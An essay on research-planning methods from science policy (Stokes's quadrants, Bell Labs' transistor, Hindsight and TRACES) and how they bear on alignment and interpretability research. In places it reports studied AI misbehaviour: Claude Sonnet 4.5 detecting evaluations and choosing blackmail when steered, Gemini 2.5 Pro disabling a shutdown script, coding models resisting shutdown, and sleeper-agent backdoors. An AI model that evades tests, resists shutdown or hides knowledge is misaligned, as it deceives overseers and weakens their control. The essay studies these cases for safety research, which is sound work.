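# Research planning frameworks from science policy and their use in AI alignment

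## Two ways to plan research, and why alignment researchers disagree about them

Research planning means deciding what to study, in what order, and when to stop. Governments, companies and funding agencies have developed several methods for it, mostly for defence, energy, medicine and electronics. AI safety researchers face the same decisions, but they agree less than researchers usually do about what they are aiming for.

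Alignment research is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people checking them. Most of these systems are large neural networks, which developers train on data instead of programming by hand, so nobody writes down a system's aims or can simply look them up afterwards. Some alignment researchers change the training, for example by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Others test trained models for deception, build tools to monitor them in use, or explain a network's behaviour by examining its internal workings (interpretability). In *Defining alignment research*, Richard Ngo tried to separate alignment research from research that makes AI more capable, but accepted that a lot of work does both.

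The Alignment Science team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described why alignment research is hard to plan. Their research matters most in a future that AI has already transformed, and they have to find technical work to do today that developers will still want then.

### Backchaining and forward-chaining

Backchaining means choosing research by starting from a desired outcome or a feared failure and working back to what somebody must do now. Forward-chaining means starting from problems that are tractable now and using the results to choose what to study next. Hybrid planning deliberately combines goal-directed and exploratory research.

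One worry is that a model misreports information it contains. For example, a company asks an AI system whether a piece of software is safe to install, and the system answers yes even though its internal computation contains the information that the software is unsafe.

A backchaining researcher starts at that false answer and asks what must have come before it. Training must have favoured the answer, or at least failed to penalise it. That could happen if human raters scored the system's answers but could not check the software themselves, because a convincing falsehood would then score as well as the truth. More careful rating would not help, so the researcher needs a way to find out what information the network contains without relying on raters' judgement. In the coming month, the researcher could train a small model on questions whose answers the researcher knows and the raters do not,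 then test whether some measurement of the network's internal activity recovers the truth when the model's answers are false. Alignment researchers call the general problem eliciting latent knowledge.

A forward-chaining researcher starts with a model and an experiment she can run in an afternoon. She asks the model two hundred factual questions, then repeats them with a remark that the user believes some wrong answer, and counts how often the reply changes. If it changes often, she tries a larger model the next day, and after that a version of the test in which the model must state a probability. A few weeks later she has a test that other people can run. She doesn't need to work out how the test relates to the software example until then, and it may not be relevant at all, since a model that changes its answers to agree with a user won't necessarily conceal a security flaw.

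The backchaining example uses a technique that adamShimi (2020) described in *The "Backchaining to Local Search" Technique in AI Alignment* and credited to the researcher Evan Hubinger. The technique is to take a feared behaviour and ask how local search could arrive at it. Local search covers training methods, such as gradient descent, that improve a network through many small adjustments. adamShimi's example is a system scored on how long its camera sees a friend called Tom smiling. Putting a photograph of a smiling Tom in front of the camera earns a perfect score. This is simpler than making the real Tom smile, and slight departures from it score worse, so training that reached this behaviour would tend to stay there. A failure with such an easy route deserves attention. If nobody can find a route, the failure may depend on a quite different learning algorithm, or the researcher may have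 missed the route.

The starting point for backchaining also matters. A researcher who starts from success looks for a sub-goal that would secure it, then for a sub-goal of that, and can easily become fixed on one path when there are many. One who starts from failure writes out how the disaster would happen and looks for the step that is easiest to prevent. Ngo describes one such failure in four steps: people build AIs much more intelligent than themselves; the AIs act autonomously in pursuit of large, long-term goals; by default those goals are not what people want; and the AIs gain control of humanity's future. Commercial incentives make the first step hard to prevent. The second and third leave more room for intervention and suggest research questions, such as which training environments reward goal-seeking, or how a system could stay safe when its designers have specified its goal slightly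 wrong.

However, breaking a link protects only against the story that contains it. This is very useful to people who expect AI to go well unless a specific thing goes wrong, but people who expect disaster by default will take little comfort from removing one route to catastrophe and will want a positive account of why a system is safe.

### What the disagreement is about

Backchaining is useful in practice because it exposes weak plans early. *Have an unreasonably specific story about the future* recommends writing down at least one concrete chain of events that leads from today's task to the outcome the researcher wants. One of its examples is a job testing an AI company's models for biological-weapons risk. For the job to help, the tests must measure something relevant to the danger, the company must listen to its testers, and a bad result must be able to make it delay a release or add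 protections. Writing out these steps shows that the plan depends mainly on the company's willingness to act, so a researcher who doubts that willingness has much less reason to take the job.

Nobody expects such a story to come true in detail. If a plan has five links and each has an independent 80% chance of holding, the whole chain has about a 33% chance. The exercise is meant to find the link that needs attention. It can also show that a piece of work is useful, but not necessarily that it is the most useful thing to do.

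The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, has a plan of this kind. A researcher there says ARC hopes to watch training to detect structure as it forms in a model, use that structure to improve a mathematical estimate of the model's behaviour, use that estimate to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and then train the model to reduce that probability. Each stage is included because the next depends on it. The plan's appeal is that developers would not have to wait for a catastrophic action to turn up in testing. But if the estimates of the model's behaviour never become good enough, the last two stages cannot be carried out.

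In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) argues more harshly for starting from the hard problem, comparing most alignment researchers to a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Wentworth attributes this to selection, using the example of two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each get a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, and produces small but tangible results. Funders can see Bob's results but cannot easily tell whether they matter, so he stays. As this repeats, the field fills with people working on whatever yields results. Soares makes a related complaint that current research proposals neglect the point at which a system's abilities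 begin to generalise widely but its alignment does not.

Wentworth's mechanism is plausible, but it is not evidence of how much alignment work is misdirected. He takes that as given and refers readers elsewhere for the argument. He also concedes that, under his model, the easy problems could be the right ones to work on.

The best-known defence of forward-chaining comes from Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic. In *How I select alignment research projects*, he says he uses both approaches and thinks alignment researchers underrate the "bottom-up" one, which means trying something plausible, seeing what happens, and working out how important it is along the way. He is wary of any project where one experiment takes more than a day, and warier still if the first result needs a month of preparation. After a day or so of experiments, he writes up the results and the motivation and sends them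 to colleagues. The most useful criticism he gets of a new proposal at this stage is often that the project would not matter much even if it succeeded completely.

Perez's main example is a set of tests for whether models express undesirable aims, such as a wish for power. He was paying a contractor to write the questions, and each round took about a week. One Friday he told his collaborators that he would get language models to write them instead, and by the end of the weekend he had a bunch of working tests and could easily produce hundreds. This is a good argument for quick experiments but a weaker one for choosing problems by their tractability, because Perez had already decided what to test for and had found a faster way to do it. Mikita Balesni, one of his interviewers, suggested that Perez generally chooses his topics top-down and his methods bottom-up. Perez answered that some of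 his topics had also come from playing with models.

A critic replied beneath the interview that this amounts to picking whatever is quick and whatever other people are talking about. Such projects reliably produce publications, the critic wrote, but somebody else would probably have done something similar anyway. Perez acknowledged that his approach is controversial on the Alignment Forum, a website where many alignment researchers publish, but said it is less so among machine-learning researchers generally. He thought the disagreement was about whether the field already has promising ideas and too few people carrying them out. If it does, fast execution adds a lot, but if the existing ideas are poor, it adds very little, and he agreed that his method would then be wrong.

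Perez does not always use the bottom-up approach. His team's work on "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviour that safety training can fail to remove, came partly from a week Hubinger spent thinking about which failures were worth demonstrating. He advises junior researchers against a purely bottom-up approach unless a mentor can supply the direction. He expects more top-down work as models become dangerous enough that developers must solve particular problems before building the next ones.

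Backchaining typically fails when the plan rests on a false picture of the future. Long chains of reasoning go wrong when they aren't tested by experiment, and several people raised this objection to Wentworth in the discussion of *The Field of AI Alignment*. Leo Gao gave two examples from the history of AI. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and almost nobody initially noticed the scaling laws paper, which showed how performance improves with size. Both proved central, but a planner working back from a theory of intelligence could well have dismissed them as superficial. Wentworth replied that some current work is clearly not on any path to the hard problems, though he made an exception for interpretability.

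*How (not) to choose a research project* also describes a more ordinary difficulty. Its team began by looking for the single most important problem in alignment and could hardly generate any ideas. The paper concludes that nobody can rank the problems well before doing some research, and that it is better to list several very important ones and start wherever a clever idea is likely to yield a lot of information. That seems right, at least for newcomers, and it is a form of hybrid planning.

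### Planning frameworks from science policy

Science policy has a longer history of trying to combine the two, and its main frameworks each began with a different question.

- Use-inspired basic research seeks fundamental understanding and also serves a practical need; the political scientist Donald Stokes used the idea to ask whether those aims really compete.
- The Heilmeier questions are a short list that DARPA, the US defence research agency, puts to a proposed programme about its aim, novelty, risk, cost, duration and tests of success, in order to decide whether it should start.
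- The ARPA model gives a programme manager a fixed term and wide discretion to assemble, steer and stop projects toward one technical goal, so that a public agency can back risky technology and still drop what is failing.
- Mission-oriented research is publicly directed research organised around a stated goal, usually with a deadline and a dedicated budget, and it addresses how a government can get many institutions to deliver one result.
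- A technology roadmap is a shared, dated statement of the performance a field will need and of the problems with no known solution, which tells companies that depend on each other what has to be ready and when.
- Backcasting means describing a desired future state first and then working back to the steps that would reach it, and planners use it when present trends lead somewhere they do not want to go.

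### Reading a track record

Supporters of every framework can point to successes, but these are poor evidence by themselves, because a method always appears to work if you study only its successes. *Scientific Grant Funding* (Azoulay and Li, 2022) describes several successes from exploratory science. The US National Science Foundation gave a young computer scientist, Ronald Rivest, a grant titled "concrete computational complexity", and he and two colleagues used it to develop the RSA algorithm, which underlies much secure communication on the internet. Another of its grants led to the discovery of a heat-tolerant bacterium in Yellowstone National Park that later made a standard method of copying DNA possible. But Azoulay and Li add that many other projects funded by the agencies behind such successes failed or brought only small gains.

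The counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the programme, is usually missing too. Azoulay and Li report that more than 40% of grants from the US National Institutes of Health produce research that a private-sector patent later cites. This shows that companies use the research, but not that they would have lacked it if the grants had gone elsewhere. A study of small-business grants from the US Department of Energy comes closer to measuring the counterfactual because it compared funded with unfunded applicants. It found that an early award roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. Azoulay and Li suggest that funders should make such comparisons routinely and consider randomised experiments to find out which funding practices are worth keeping. Those experiments would provide more evidence about a planning method, because comparing funded with unfunded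 applicants measures only the effect of the money. Measuring the effect of the method would require comparing programmes with similar budgets but different methods, and such programmes are rare.

Timing can mislead in the same way. Perez's weekend of work succeeded because language models had recently become good enough to write test questions, and he says that each new generation of models leaves many easy discoveries to be made. A researcher with the same habits five years earlier would have had much less to find.

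Governments have traced finished technologies back to their origins to learn whether directed or undirected research contributes more to innovation, but with little success. Lane (2023), in *H – Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, describes how the US Department of Defense tried this in the 1960s and how the National Science Foundation responded with its own studies. Lane sides firmly with the Defense Department and calls the rival studies unscientific. However, both agencies had budgets at stake, and the answer can depend on which technology researchers choose to trace and how far back they go.

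We can still compare cases by asking what the target was, who could change the plan, and what result would have counted as failure. The answers are very different for two of Azoulay and Li's examples. In 2006 the film company Netflix offered $1 million to any team that could improve its recommendation algorithm by a set measure of prediction error. Netflix fixed the target, more than 2,000 teams were free to change their methods, and the contest would plainly have failed if nobody had improved on the existing algorithm. Rivest's grant named only a general area of theory. He could change his plan whenever he liked, and it is hard to say what result would have counted as failure. So although RSA was an excellent return on the money, it is very weak evidence that the agency knew how to choose projects.

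## Use-inspired basic research: Pasteur, the transistor and the tests of Stokes's quadrants

In its early years, the agency behind Rivest's grant worked from the view that pure research is the main source of new technology. That view comes mainly from Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the US government's research effort during the Second World War. As the war ended, scientists wanted to keep their federal money without the federal control that came with it, and Bush gave them an argument for this in a report to the president, *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945).

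In Bush's account, basic research seeks general knowledge of nature, and scientists do it without thinking about practical ends. Even so, it determines how fast technology advances. Other people turn its results into applied research, then development, and finally products. Policy writers call this sequence the linear model. Bush also expected applied work to displace basic work wherever an institution mixed the two, so he thought a government that wanted useful technology should fund good scientists without directing their work.

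In his lecture *Completing the Bush Model*, which presents the argument of his book *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), Stokes credited Bush with a golden age of American science but thought he had misdescribed how science works. Louis Pasteur has no sensible place on a line from basic to applied research. He wanted to understand microbes at the most fundamental level, which puts him at one end, and to stop wine spoiling and sheep dying, which puts him at the other. Placing him at the midpoint would suggest that he cared moderately about both. Stokes therefore replaced the line with two axes, one for how much a quest for fundamental understanding motivates the research and one for how much considerations of use do. Both are matters of degree, but people usually draw them as four cells.

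| | Use is not a motive | Use is a motive |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks fundamental understanding | Pure basic research (Bohr) | Use-inspired basic research (Pasteur) |
| Does not seek it | No name (a bird guide) | Pure applied research (Edison) |

Niels Bohr had no application in mind when he worked out a model of the atom. Thomas Edison wanted commercial electric light and gave his staff no time for the science behind it. When he noticed an odd effect while heating a filament in a vacuum, he only wrote it down. The economist Nathan Rosenberg remarked that Edison might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron if he had followed up the effect.

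The fourth cell, which Stokes never named, holds research that systematically explores particular phenomena without seeking a general explanation or a use. Klahr (2019), in *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant*, quotes Stokes's description of it, which gives the example of the records of markings and sightings behind Peterson's guide to North American birds. Someone who catalogues a language model's odd behaviours out of curiosity is doing similar work. Many people assume the cell is empty, but it matters to Stokes's argument because it shows that the two axes are independent.

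Stokes also objected to the direction of the linear model. Irving Langmuir, a chemist at General Electric, became fascinated by the surfaces of the company's electronic components, which nobody had seen before engineers made them. His explanation of their physics won a Nobel Prize and led to valuable patents. Langmuir used science to explain something that technology had already produced, as interpretability researchers now try to do with neural networks. Stokes thought that scientific understanding and technical know-how can each advance for years on their own, and that use-inspired research often links them.

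### Pasteur's fermentation studies

Pasteur started out as a crystallographer, working on a puzzle about racemic acid that had no practical purpose. His work on fermentation began with a practical need. As The Roots of Progress' *Pasteur's quadrant* briefly describes, French makers of wine, beer and vinegar wanted better processes, and Pasteur took on the ordinary industrial work of improving them.

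To improve the processes, Pasteur had to find out what was happening in the vats. He showed that microbes play a part in fermentation and discovered that some organisms can live without oxygen. By then, a project to make better vinegar had become a study of how living things get energy, and the scientific result mattered far more than the industrial one.

Decades later, Pasteur was studying diseases of livestock when a botched experiment gave him the clue that led to the first engineered vaccine. The Roots of Progress treats this as the reverse case, in which a purely scientific project produced a practical goal. Stokes, however, lists anthrax in sheep and cholera in chickens among the practical problems that drove Pasteur's research, and holds that all of the mature Pasteur's studies were applied. Two sympathetic readers therefore put the same work in different quadrants, which suggests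 that the quadrants are harder to apply than they seem.

### The transistor at Bell Labs

The transistor is a better-documented case. In *The Link Between Science and Invention*, Nelson (1962) reconstructed its development from laboratory records, letters and conversations with staff at Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T.

An amplifier makes a weak electrical signal stronger. In the early 1940s engineers used vacuum tubes for this, which were large and needed a lot of power. Several physicists suspected that semiconductors, materials such as germanium and silicon that conduct electricity less well than metals, could do the same job. They reasoned mostly by analogy. A vacuum tube lets current through in one direction only, and adding a grid makes it amplify. Semiconductors also favour one direction, so they might amplify too. But the region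 of the semiconductor that favours one direction was too thin to fit a grid into.

Electrons, which are negative, and "holes", which behave as if they were positive, both carry current in a semiconductor. Impurities determine which kind is in the majority. A. H. Wilson's 1931 theory contained most of what physicists needed to understand this, but they almost entirely ignored the minority carriers.

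In 1945 the physicist William Shockley persuaded Bell to bring its solid-state researchers together. The new group had about half a million dollars a year, enough for 20 to 30 scientists, and probably fewer than half of them worked on semiconductors. Bell had a practical reason to study semiconductors, since better ones would improve communications equipment, but it did not commit to one device. Shockley himself badly wanted an amplifier, but early project reports gave the purpose as advancing knowledge of semiconductors and mentioned devices only as examples of what might follow.

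His first design used an external electric field to change the number of electrons free to move in the material. His calculations predicted that the design would amplify a signal. In experiments in 1946 and 1947, the effect was sometimes in the wrong direction, and when it was in the right direction, it was about a thousandth of the predicted size.

John Bardeen suggested that the field was acting on electrons trapped at the surface, which could not carry current. Bardeen, Shockley and Walter Brattain then switched to experiments on surfaces, partly to test Bardeen's theory and partly to find a way round the problem. In one experiment in late 1947, Bardeen and Brattain placed two contacts close together on a germanium crystal. When they connected a battery to the first contact, the current through the second increased. The device amplified, but it worked on a different principle from the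 one they had been trying to use.

Explaining this result finally drew attention to minority carriers, because holes were flowing through a crystal where most carriers were electrons. Once Shockley saw that minority carriers mattered, he could design a second device on paper, the junction transistor, which had three semiconductor layers. Nelson writes that here "the theory was the invention". By 1951 Bell had a reliable version that was better than the first device in most ways. The same theory also led to better rectifiers and contributed to the solar battery.

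Bell chose the field for its practical uses, and the scientific question arose from a device that had failed. Answering that question led to a device that nobody could have listed as an option in 1945. Nelson found no sign that Bell tried to list the alternatives and calculate which was best.

This worked partly because the test of success did not depend on how the device worked. An amplifier's output is bigger than its input, whatever the mechanism, so Bardeen and Brattain recognised one immediately in an experiment meant for something else. Alignment researchers rarely have such a test. If a model lies less often on a set of questions, it may have become more honest, or it may have learned to recognise the questions. Bell's physicists also had a nearly complete theory and very pure crystals on which to try it. Alignment researchers have no equivalent of Wilson's theory, but they have something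 like the crystals, since they can copy a network, run it as often as they like and record all its internal activity.

### Tracing technologies back to research

Two detailed stories cannot show how common this pattern is. In the 1960s, two US government agencies tried to find out by counting, and Lane sided with the Defense Department in the resulting dispute.

For *Project Hindsight* (1969), the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering had teams of specialists examine 20 weapon systems and other major items of military equipment. Each team looked for technology that an earlier system with roughly the same job had lacked, then traced it back to "events", meaning a new idea and the work that tested it. Of the 710 events they documented, about 61% had aimed at a specific system's requirements, and over 85% of the technological ones came after a group with a practical problem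 had defined that problem. Basic research on an assigned problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more.

The National Science Foundation responded to Hindsight's early findings with *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). It traced five innovations back as far as the 1850s: the videotape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory) and matrix isolation, a chemical technique. About 70% of the events it found were "nonmission" research, done to understand something without regard to its application, and the study concluded that all five innovations originated in such work.

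The time window explains much of the disagreement. Hindsight counted only work done after 1945, so it covered roughly 20 years. In TRACES, about 70% of the nonmission (pure science) events happened more than 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones. If TRACES had left out those older events, the nonmission share of all events would have fallen from 70% to roughly half, on these figures.

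But half is still much more than Hindsight's results would suggest, so the choice of cases must matter too. Hindsight mostly shows what improves a mature technology, because it compared each weapon with its predecessor and so didn't count any science that both relied on, such as Newton's mechanics. TRACES shows what comes before a new technology, because it covered new kinds of product and stopped at their first introduction, which left out the years of engineering that usually follow. Its teams also classified their own events under fairly loose definitions.

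Alignment researchers disagree about which of these situations they are in. Hindsight is encouraging for those who expect better versions of today's training and monitoring methods to be enough, while TRACES is more relevant to those who think alignment needs a new kind of method. Neither study shows how likely a project is to succeed, because both started from finished technologies and worked backwards.

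The Hindsight report was more careful than its reputation suggests. It warned against drawing conclusions about the value of fundamental science, and doubted that people looking for a smaller amplifier could have invented the transistor without knowing wave mechanics or the theory of electrons in solids. It also identified four bodies of scientific work that many of the weapons relied on, including transistor technology and information theory. Most of that research was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew in detail the problems design engineers faced. This is very close to what Stokes later called use-inspired basic research.

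### Patents that cite papers

Later researchers could follow citations through databases instead of interviewing engineers, so they could start from every grant and include the failures. *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (Li, Azoulay and Sampat, 2017) examined 365,380 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2007. Only 8.4% of the grants led directly to a patent, but 31% produced articles that private-sector patents later cited. Azoulay and Li give a higher figure for the latter, more than 40%, but the youngest grants in the 2017 sample had had little time to attract citations. Under 1% of the grants led directly to a patent on an approved drug, and about 5% produced articles that such a patent cited.

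Li and colleagues then compared basic with applied grants and found very little difference. Patents cited research from 35% of the grants that targeted a disease and from 30% of the others. The rates were also similar for grants that involved patients and those that did not, and for projects that the agency had requested and those that scientists had proposed themselves. Even grants for work on simple organisms had nearly the same rate as grants for work on animals more like humans.

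This counts against Bush's claim that basic research has a special power to generate technology, and equally against the suspicion that basic research is a luxury. It doesn't quite test Stokes's quadrants, because the measures mostly capture whether a grant had a practical focus, not whether it was also aimed at fundamental understanding. They therefore cannot separate Pasteur's quadrant from Edison's. Patent citations are also a rough measure of influence, since applicants cite papers partly for legal reasons and citations don't capture the training a grant provided.

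Li and colleagues counted only patents that cite a paper directly. Ahmadpoor and Jones (2017), in *The Dual Frontier*, measured longer chains, in which a patent cites another patent that cites a paper, and so on. According to *Beyond Patents*, in Issues in Science and Technology, they found that 61% of patents connect back to at least one research article, and 80% of articles with at least one citation connect forward to a patent. The typical distance was two to four steps. This makes it hard to argue that science and technology are separate. But a paper four citations away from a patent may have had very little influence on it, and the method doesn't show why researchers did the work.

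In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues came closer to measuring the counterfactual. They used quirks in NIH funding rules that gave some research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. An extra $10 million in funding led to 2.3 more private-sector patents. However, the study did not measure whether the motive behind the research made a difference.

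### Criticisms, and the idea of a cycle

Stokes's scheme classifies research by its motives, but a funder cares about results, and a study in Pasteur's cell can fail at both of its aims. His defenders can reply that Bush claimed curiosity and usefulness conflict as motives, and that Pasteur's example alone is enough to show they need not. Klahr adds that Stokes never ranked the cells. Later writers drew arrows on the diagram pointing towards Pasteur, and one pair suggested that academics in the Bohr and Edison cells probably do not belong in professional schools. Klahr is right that reading a ranking into the diagram misreads Stokes, but without one the scheme gives a funder much less to act on.

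The labels are also easy to apply after the fact. At Bell, several of the semiconductor scientists had little interest in applications, Shockley wanted both a theory and an amplifier, and the company wanted better telephones, so the project's cell depends on whose motives count. The best solution is to classify the work by what people wrote down at the start. Bell's early reports, written before anyone knew how the work would turn out, put understanding first and listed possible devices as examples.

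The lack of advice on management is a more serious weakness. Stokes wanted institutions that could combine judgements of social need with judgements of scientific promise, but he left their design to others. Nelson's account of Bell is more helpful. Bell steered research mainly through hiring. It employed no geneticists and few organic chemists, so most of what its scientists found interesting had some chance of helping the telephone system. Within those limits, they chose their own problems and could drop them to help a colleague. If someone's work strayed too far from Bell's needs for too long, managers first applied informal pressure and eventually asked the person to return to relevant work or leave.

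This policy assumed that good science in the right field would usually turn out to be useful. *Science quality and the value of inventions* (Poege, 2019) offers some support, with evidence that patents are far more likely to cite highly cited papers and that patents building on such papers are worth more. Nelson thought the policy suited only organisations with a wide range of products, because others could not count on using whatever their scientists found. A large AI company may have that range, but a small nonprofit with a one-year grant to develop a single method does not.

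*The Discovery-Invention Cycle* (Narayanamurti, Odumosu and Vinsel, 2013) argues for dropping the distinction between basic and applied research. Narayanamurti and his colleagues traced how knowledge developed in the work behind a group of Nobel Prizes in physics. They described a cycle between discovery, which produces new knowledge about the world, and invention, which produces a new tool or process. Each can make the other possible. *Cycles of Invention and Discovery* (Narayanamurti and Odumosu, 2016) develops the argument with the transistor, the laser and magnetic resonance imaging as examples.

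The Roots of Progress reached a similar view from the cases of the transistor and Pasteur. At any given moment, people on a project are usually trying either to discover something or to invent something, and these projects stood out for how quickly people switched between the two. That fits Bell's history better than a fixed position on a diagram does. In practice, it means a laboratory needs people who can do both kinds of work and funding that lets them switch without a new application. Buck (2022), in *Should We Abandon the Distinction Between Basic and Applied Research?*, recommends the model to new US funding agencies.

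The evidence for the cycle is still weak because it comes from Nobel Prizes, which are a sample of successes. Goldstein and Narayanamurti later looked for work that combined discovery and invention in US energy research, where they could compare funding programmes.

### Choosing an alignment project

Suppose a researcher is deciding between a test for whether a model conceals security flaws and a study of how networks store facts in general. Stokes's scheme shows that she may not have to choose between relevance and depth. She could let the concealment problem determine which facts and networks she studies and still aim for an explanation that holds beyond them. She should also be able to name someone who would use the answer, such as the team that decides whether to release a model. The Hindsight report suggested that research gets used when scientists know which engineers need it and engineers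 know which scientists are working on their problem. She can check both conditions with a few conversations before she starts.

Stokes's scheme gives no way to rank two projects that are both use-inspired basic research, or to check whether the use is real. Pasteur's clients had wine that had already gone bad, but many alignment researchers worry about systems that nobody has built. Their "considerations of use" are therefore partly forecasts, and a project can look use-inspired while serving a need that never arises.

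She also has to decide what to do when her first method fails. When the field-effect amplifier failed, Bell's group investigated why instead of just abandoning it or continuing to adjust it, because Bardeen had an explanation they could test. Similarly, if a probe of a network's internal activity doesn't recover the information she is looking for, she can investigate whether that information is absent, stored in another form, or present but undetectable by that probe. This is worth doing if an experiment could distinguish these possibilities. Otherwise, she should probably try something else.

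Finally, she has to consider time. In Hindsight, directed basic research typically took nine years to go from idea to use, even with a customer waiting. Software spreads faster than missile parts, so alignment results could reach developers much sooner. But if she expects dangerous systems within a few years, she has good reason to prefer questions where even a partial answer would give developers something to use.

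## The 2025–2026 dispute over how to plan interpretability research

The probe in that example is one of the simplest tools in interpretability. Since late 2025, interpretability researchers have argued openly about whether to concentrate on applying such tools to urgent safety problems or on explaining neural networks much more thoroughly. They mostly agree about what particular experiments found, but disagree about what to work on next and how long to persist with a line of work that has not yet produced useful results.

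### What interpretability researchers do

At each layer of its network, a language model represents every fragment of text as a list of numbers, often thousands long, called activations. Training determines these numbers, but nobody labels them, so interpretability researchers try to work out what they represent and how the network uses them. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks for the mechanisms behind a model's behaviour.

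Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can tell secure software from insecure software. She shows it a thousand programs, half of them with a known flaw, and records the activations at one layer as the model finishes reading each program. She then fits a linear probe, which is a weight for each activation plus a constant:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

She chooses the weights so that flawed programs score above zero and safe ones below. If there were only three activations, with weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and a constant of −1, a program with activations of 1.2, 0.3 and 0.8 would score 1.5, so the probe would label it flawed. If the probe also works on programs she didn't use to fit it, that layer contains information about the flaw.

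Finding information in a network doesn't show that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), warns that researchers must still think carefully about what they can conclude from the presence of information alone. One further test is steering, in which researchers add a direction to the activations or subtract it while the model is running, and see whether its answers change.

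A probe also finds only what the researcher already has examples of. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to avoid this limit. It rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, and for any given text nearly all the f values are zero. Researchers train the autoencoder to rebuild the original activations accurately with few nonzero f values. They then read the texts that make a particular f nonzero and guess what it stands for. By mid-2024 they could do this on models with billions of parameters, and many hoped it would be a step towards reverse-engineering a whole network.

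### The pragmatic vision

On 1 December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which announced that their team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and thought it had measured its progress badly. It had compared designs by how accurately each reconstructed the activations with a given number of active entries. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for a sparse autoencoder to be useful.

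The team learned much more from trying to use the autoencoders. The team had predicted that probes built on dictionary entries would perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was largely false. The autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model, but they were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a representation of whether the model has any information about a particular person. The team concluded that the autoencoders were useful, but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

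An Anthropic result on Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a similar impression. The model's rate of misbehaviour dropped to 0% in the usual pre-release alignment tests because it had become much better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The team derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

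DeepMind's third case needed no access to the network's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through a list of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Other researchers later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with such instructions.

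Google DeepMind drew a planning method from these cases that combines backchaining with a test. A researcher starts with an account of how the work could help the arrival of human-level AI go well. She then picks a problem that somebody must solve for that account to come true, and calls it her North Star. Because the North Star usually concerns future models, she also needs a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards it.

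For example, if the North Star is to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems, one team can train a current model to have a hidden goal and ask other researchers to discover it. A proxy task is good if success would make the researchers more confident about the real problem. Once they have a good proxy task, they should try the easiest methods first, such as changing the prompt or fitting a probe, and invent new ones only when those fail.

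The method allows exploratory projects to begin without a proxy task, provided that they study something likely to matter and have a time limit. The team aims for two weeks and recommends at most one extension. At the end, the researcher must find an objective way to check what she has learned. For instance, two junior researchers working with the team were studying why models invent facts when they noticed dictionary entries that were active only for people and things the model recognised. They checked their interpretation by steering with those entries, which made the model invent answers to questions it would otherwise have declined, or decline questions it could easily answer.

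The Sonnet 4.5 result did not come from this method. Lindsey's team asked what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and found that it chose blackmail more often in a test scenario. The blackmail rate could not have served as a target, because trying to increase it would have ruined the measurement. Another of Lindsey's projects began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and took a month or two to produce anything definite. A strict two-week limit could easily have ended it. DeepMind's post reports all this and attributes the success to Lindsey's good judgement and early access to new models, where discoveries are easier to make. These explanations are reasonable, but they mean that DeepMind's leading example supports the choice of problem much more than the use of proxy tasks to guide the work.

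### The case for deep understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, writing in a personal capacity. His first argument is that understanding makes it easier to distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is scheming. Similarly, programmers often look for a fault by printing one value at a time, which can mislead them for hours. With a debugger, they can inspect the program's internal state and may see at once that several of their assumptions were wrong.

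His second argument is that human-level AI will probably look very different from current models, so researchers need knowledge that will still apply to it. If they don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working.

Gao also denied that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers who propose a circuit, a small part of a network that they think produces some behaviour, can disable everything else and see whether the behaviour remains. In 2022, researchers explained how a small model picks the right name to complete a sentence. Their circuit had more than two dozen components with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao's group has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, it did so by training new models to be unusually simple inside, and has yet to show that the approach extends to the models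 people use.

Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests Gao can think of. He sees this as plenty of room to improve, but one would also expect zeros if full understanding were out of reach, as a critic suggested in a comment on his post. The critic argued that a large model contains more detail than any person can hold in mind, and that even one fully reliable answer about it would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. The critic added that if ambitious researchers settle for answers that are only more reliable than today's, it is hard to see how they differ from pragmatic researchers.

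A supporter gave a better reason to keep the two separate. Pragmatic methods usually produce a signal, such as a lie detector's score, and developers then adjust the model until the signal looks good. This rewards models whose lies the detector misses. A researcher who understood why the model lied could correct the cause. The supporter accepted that this might take ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

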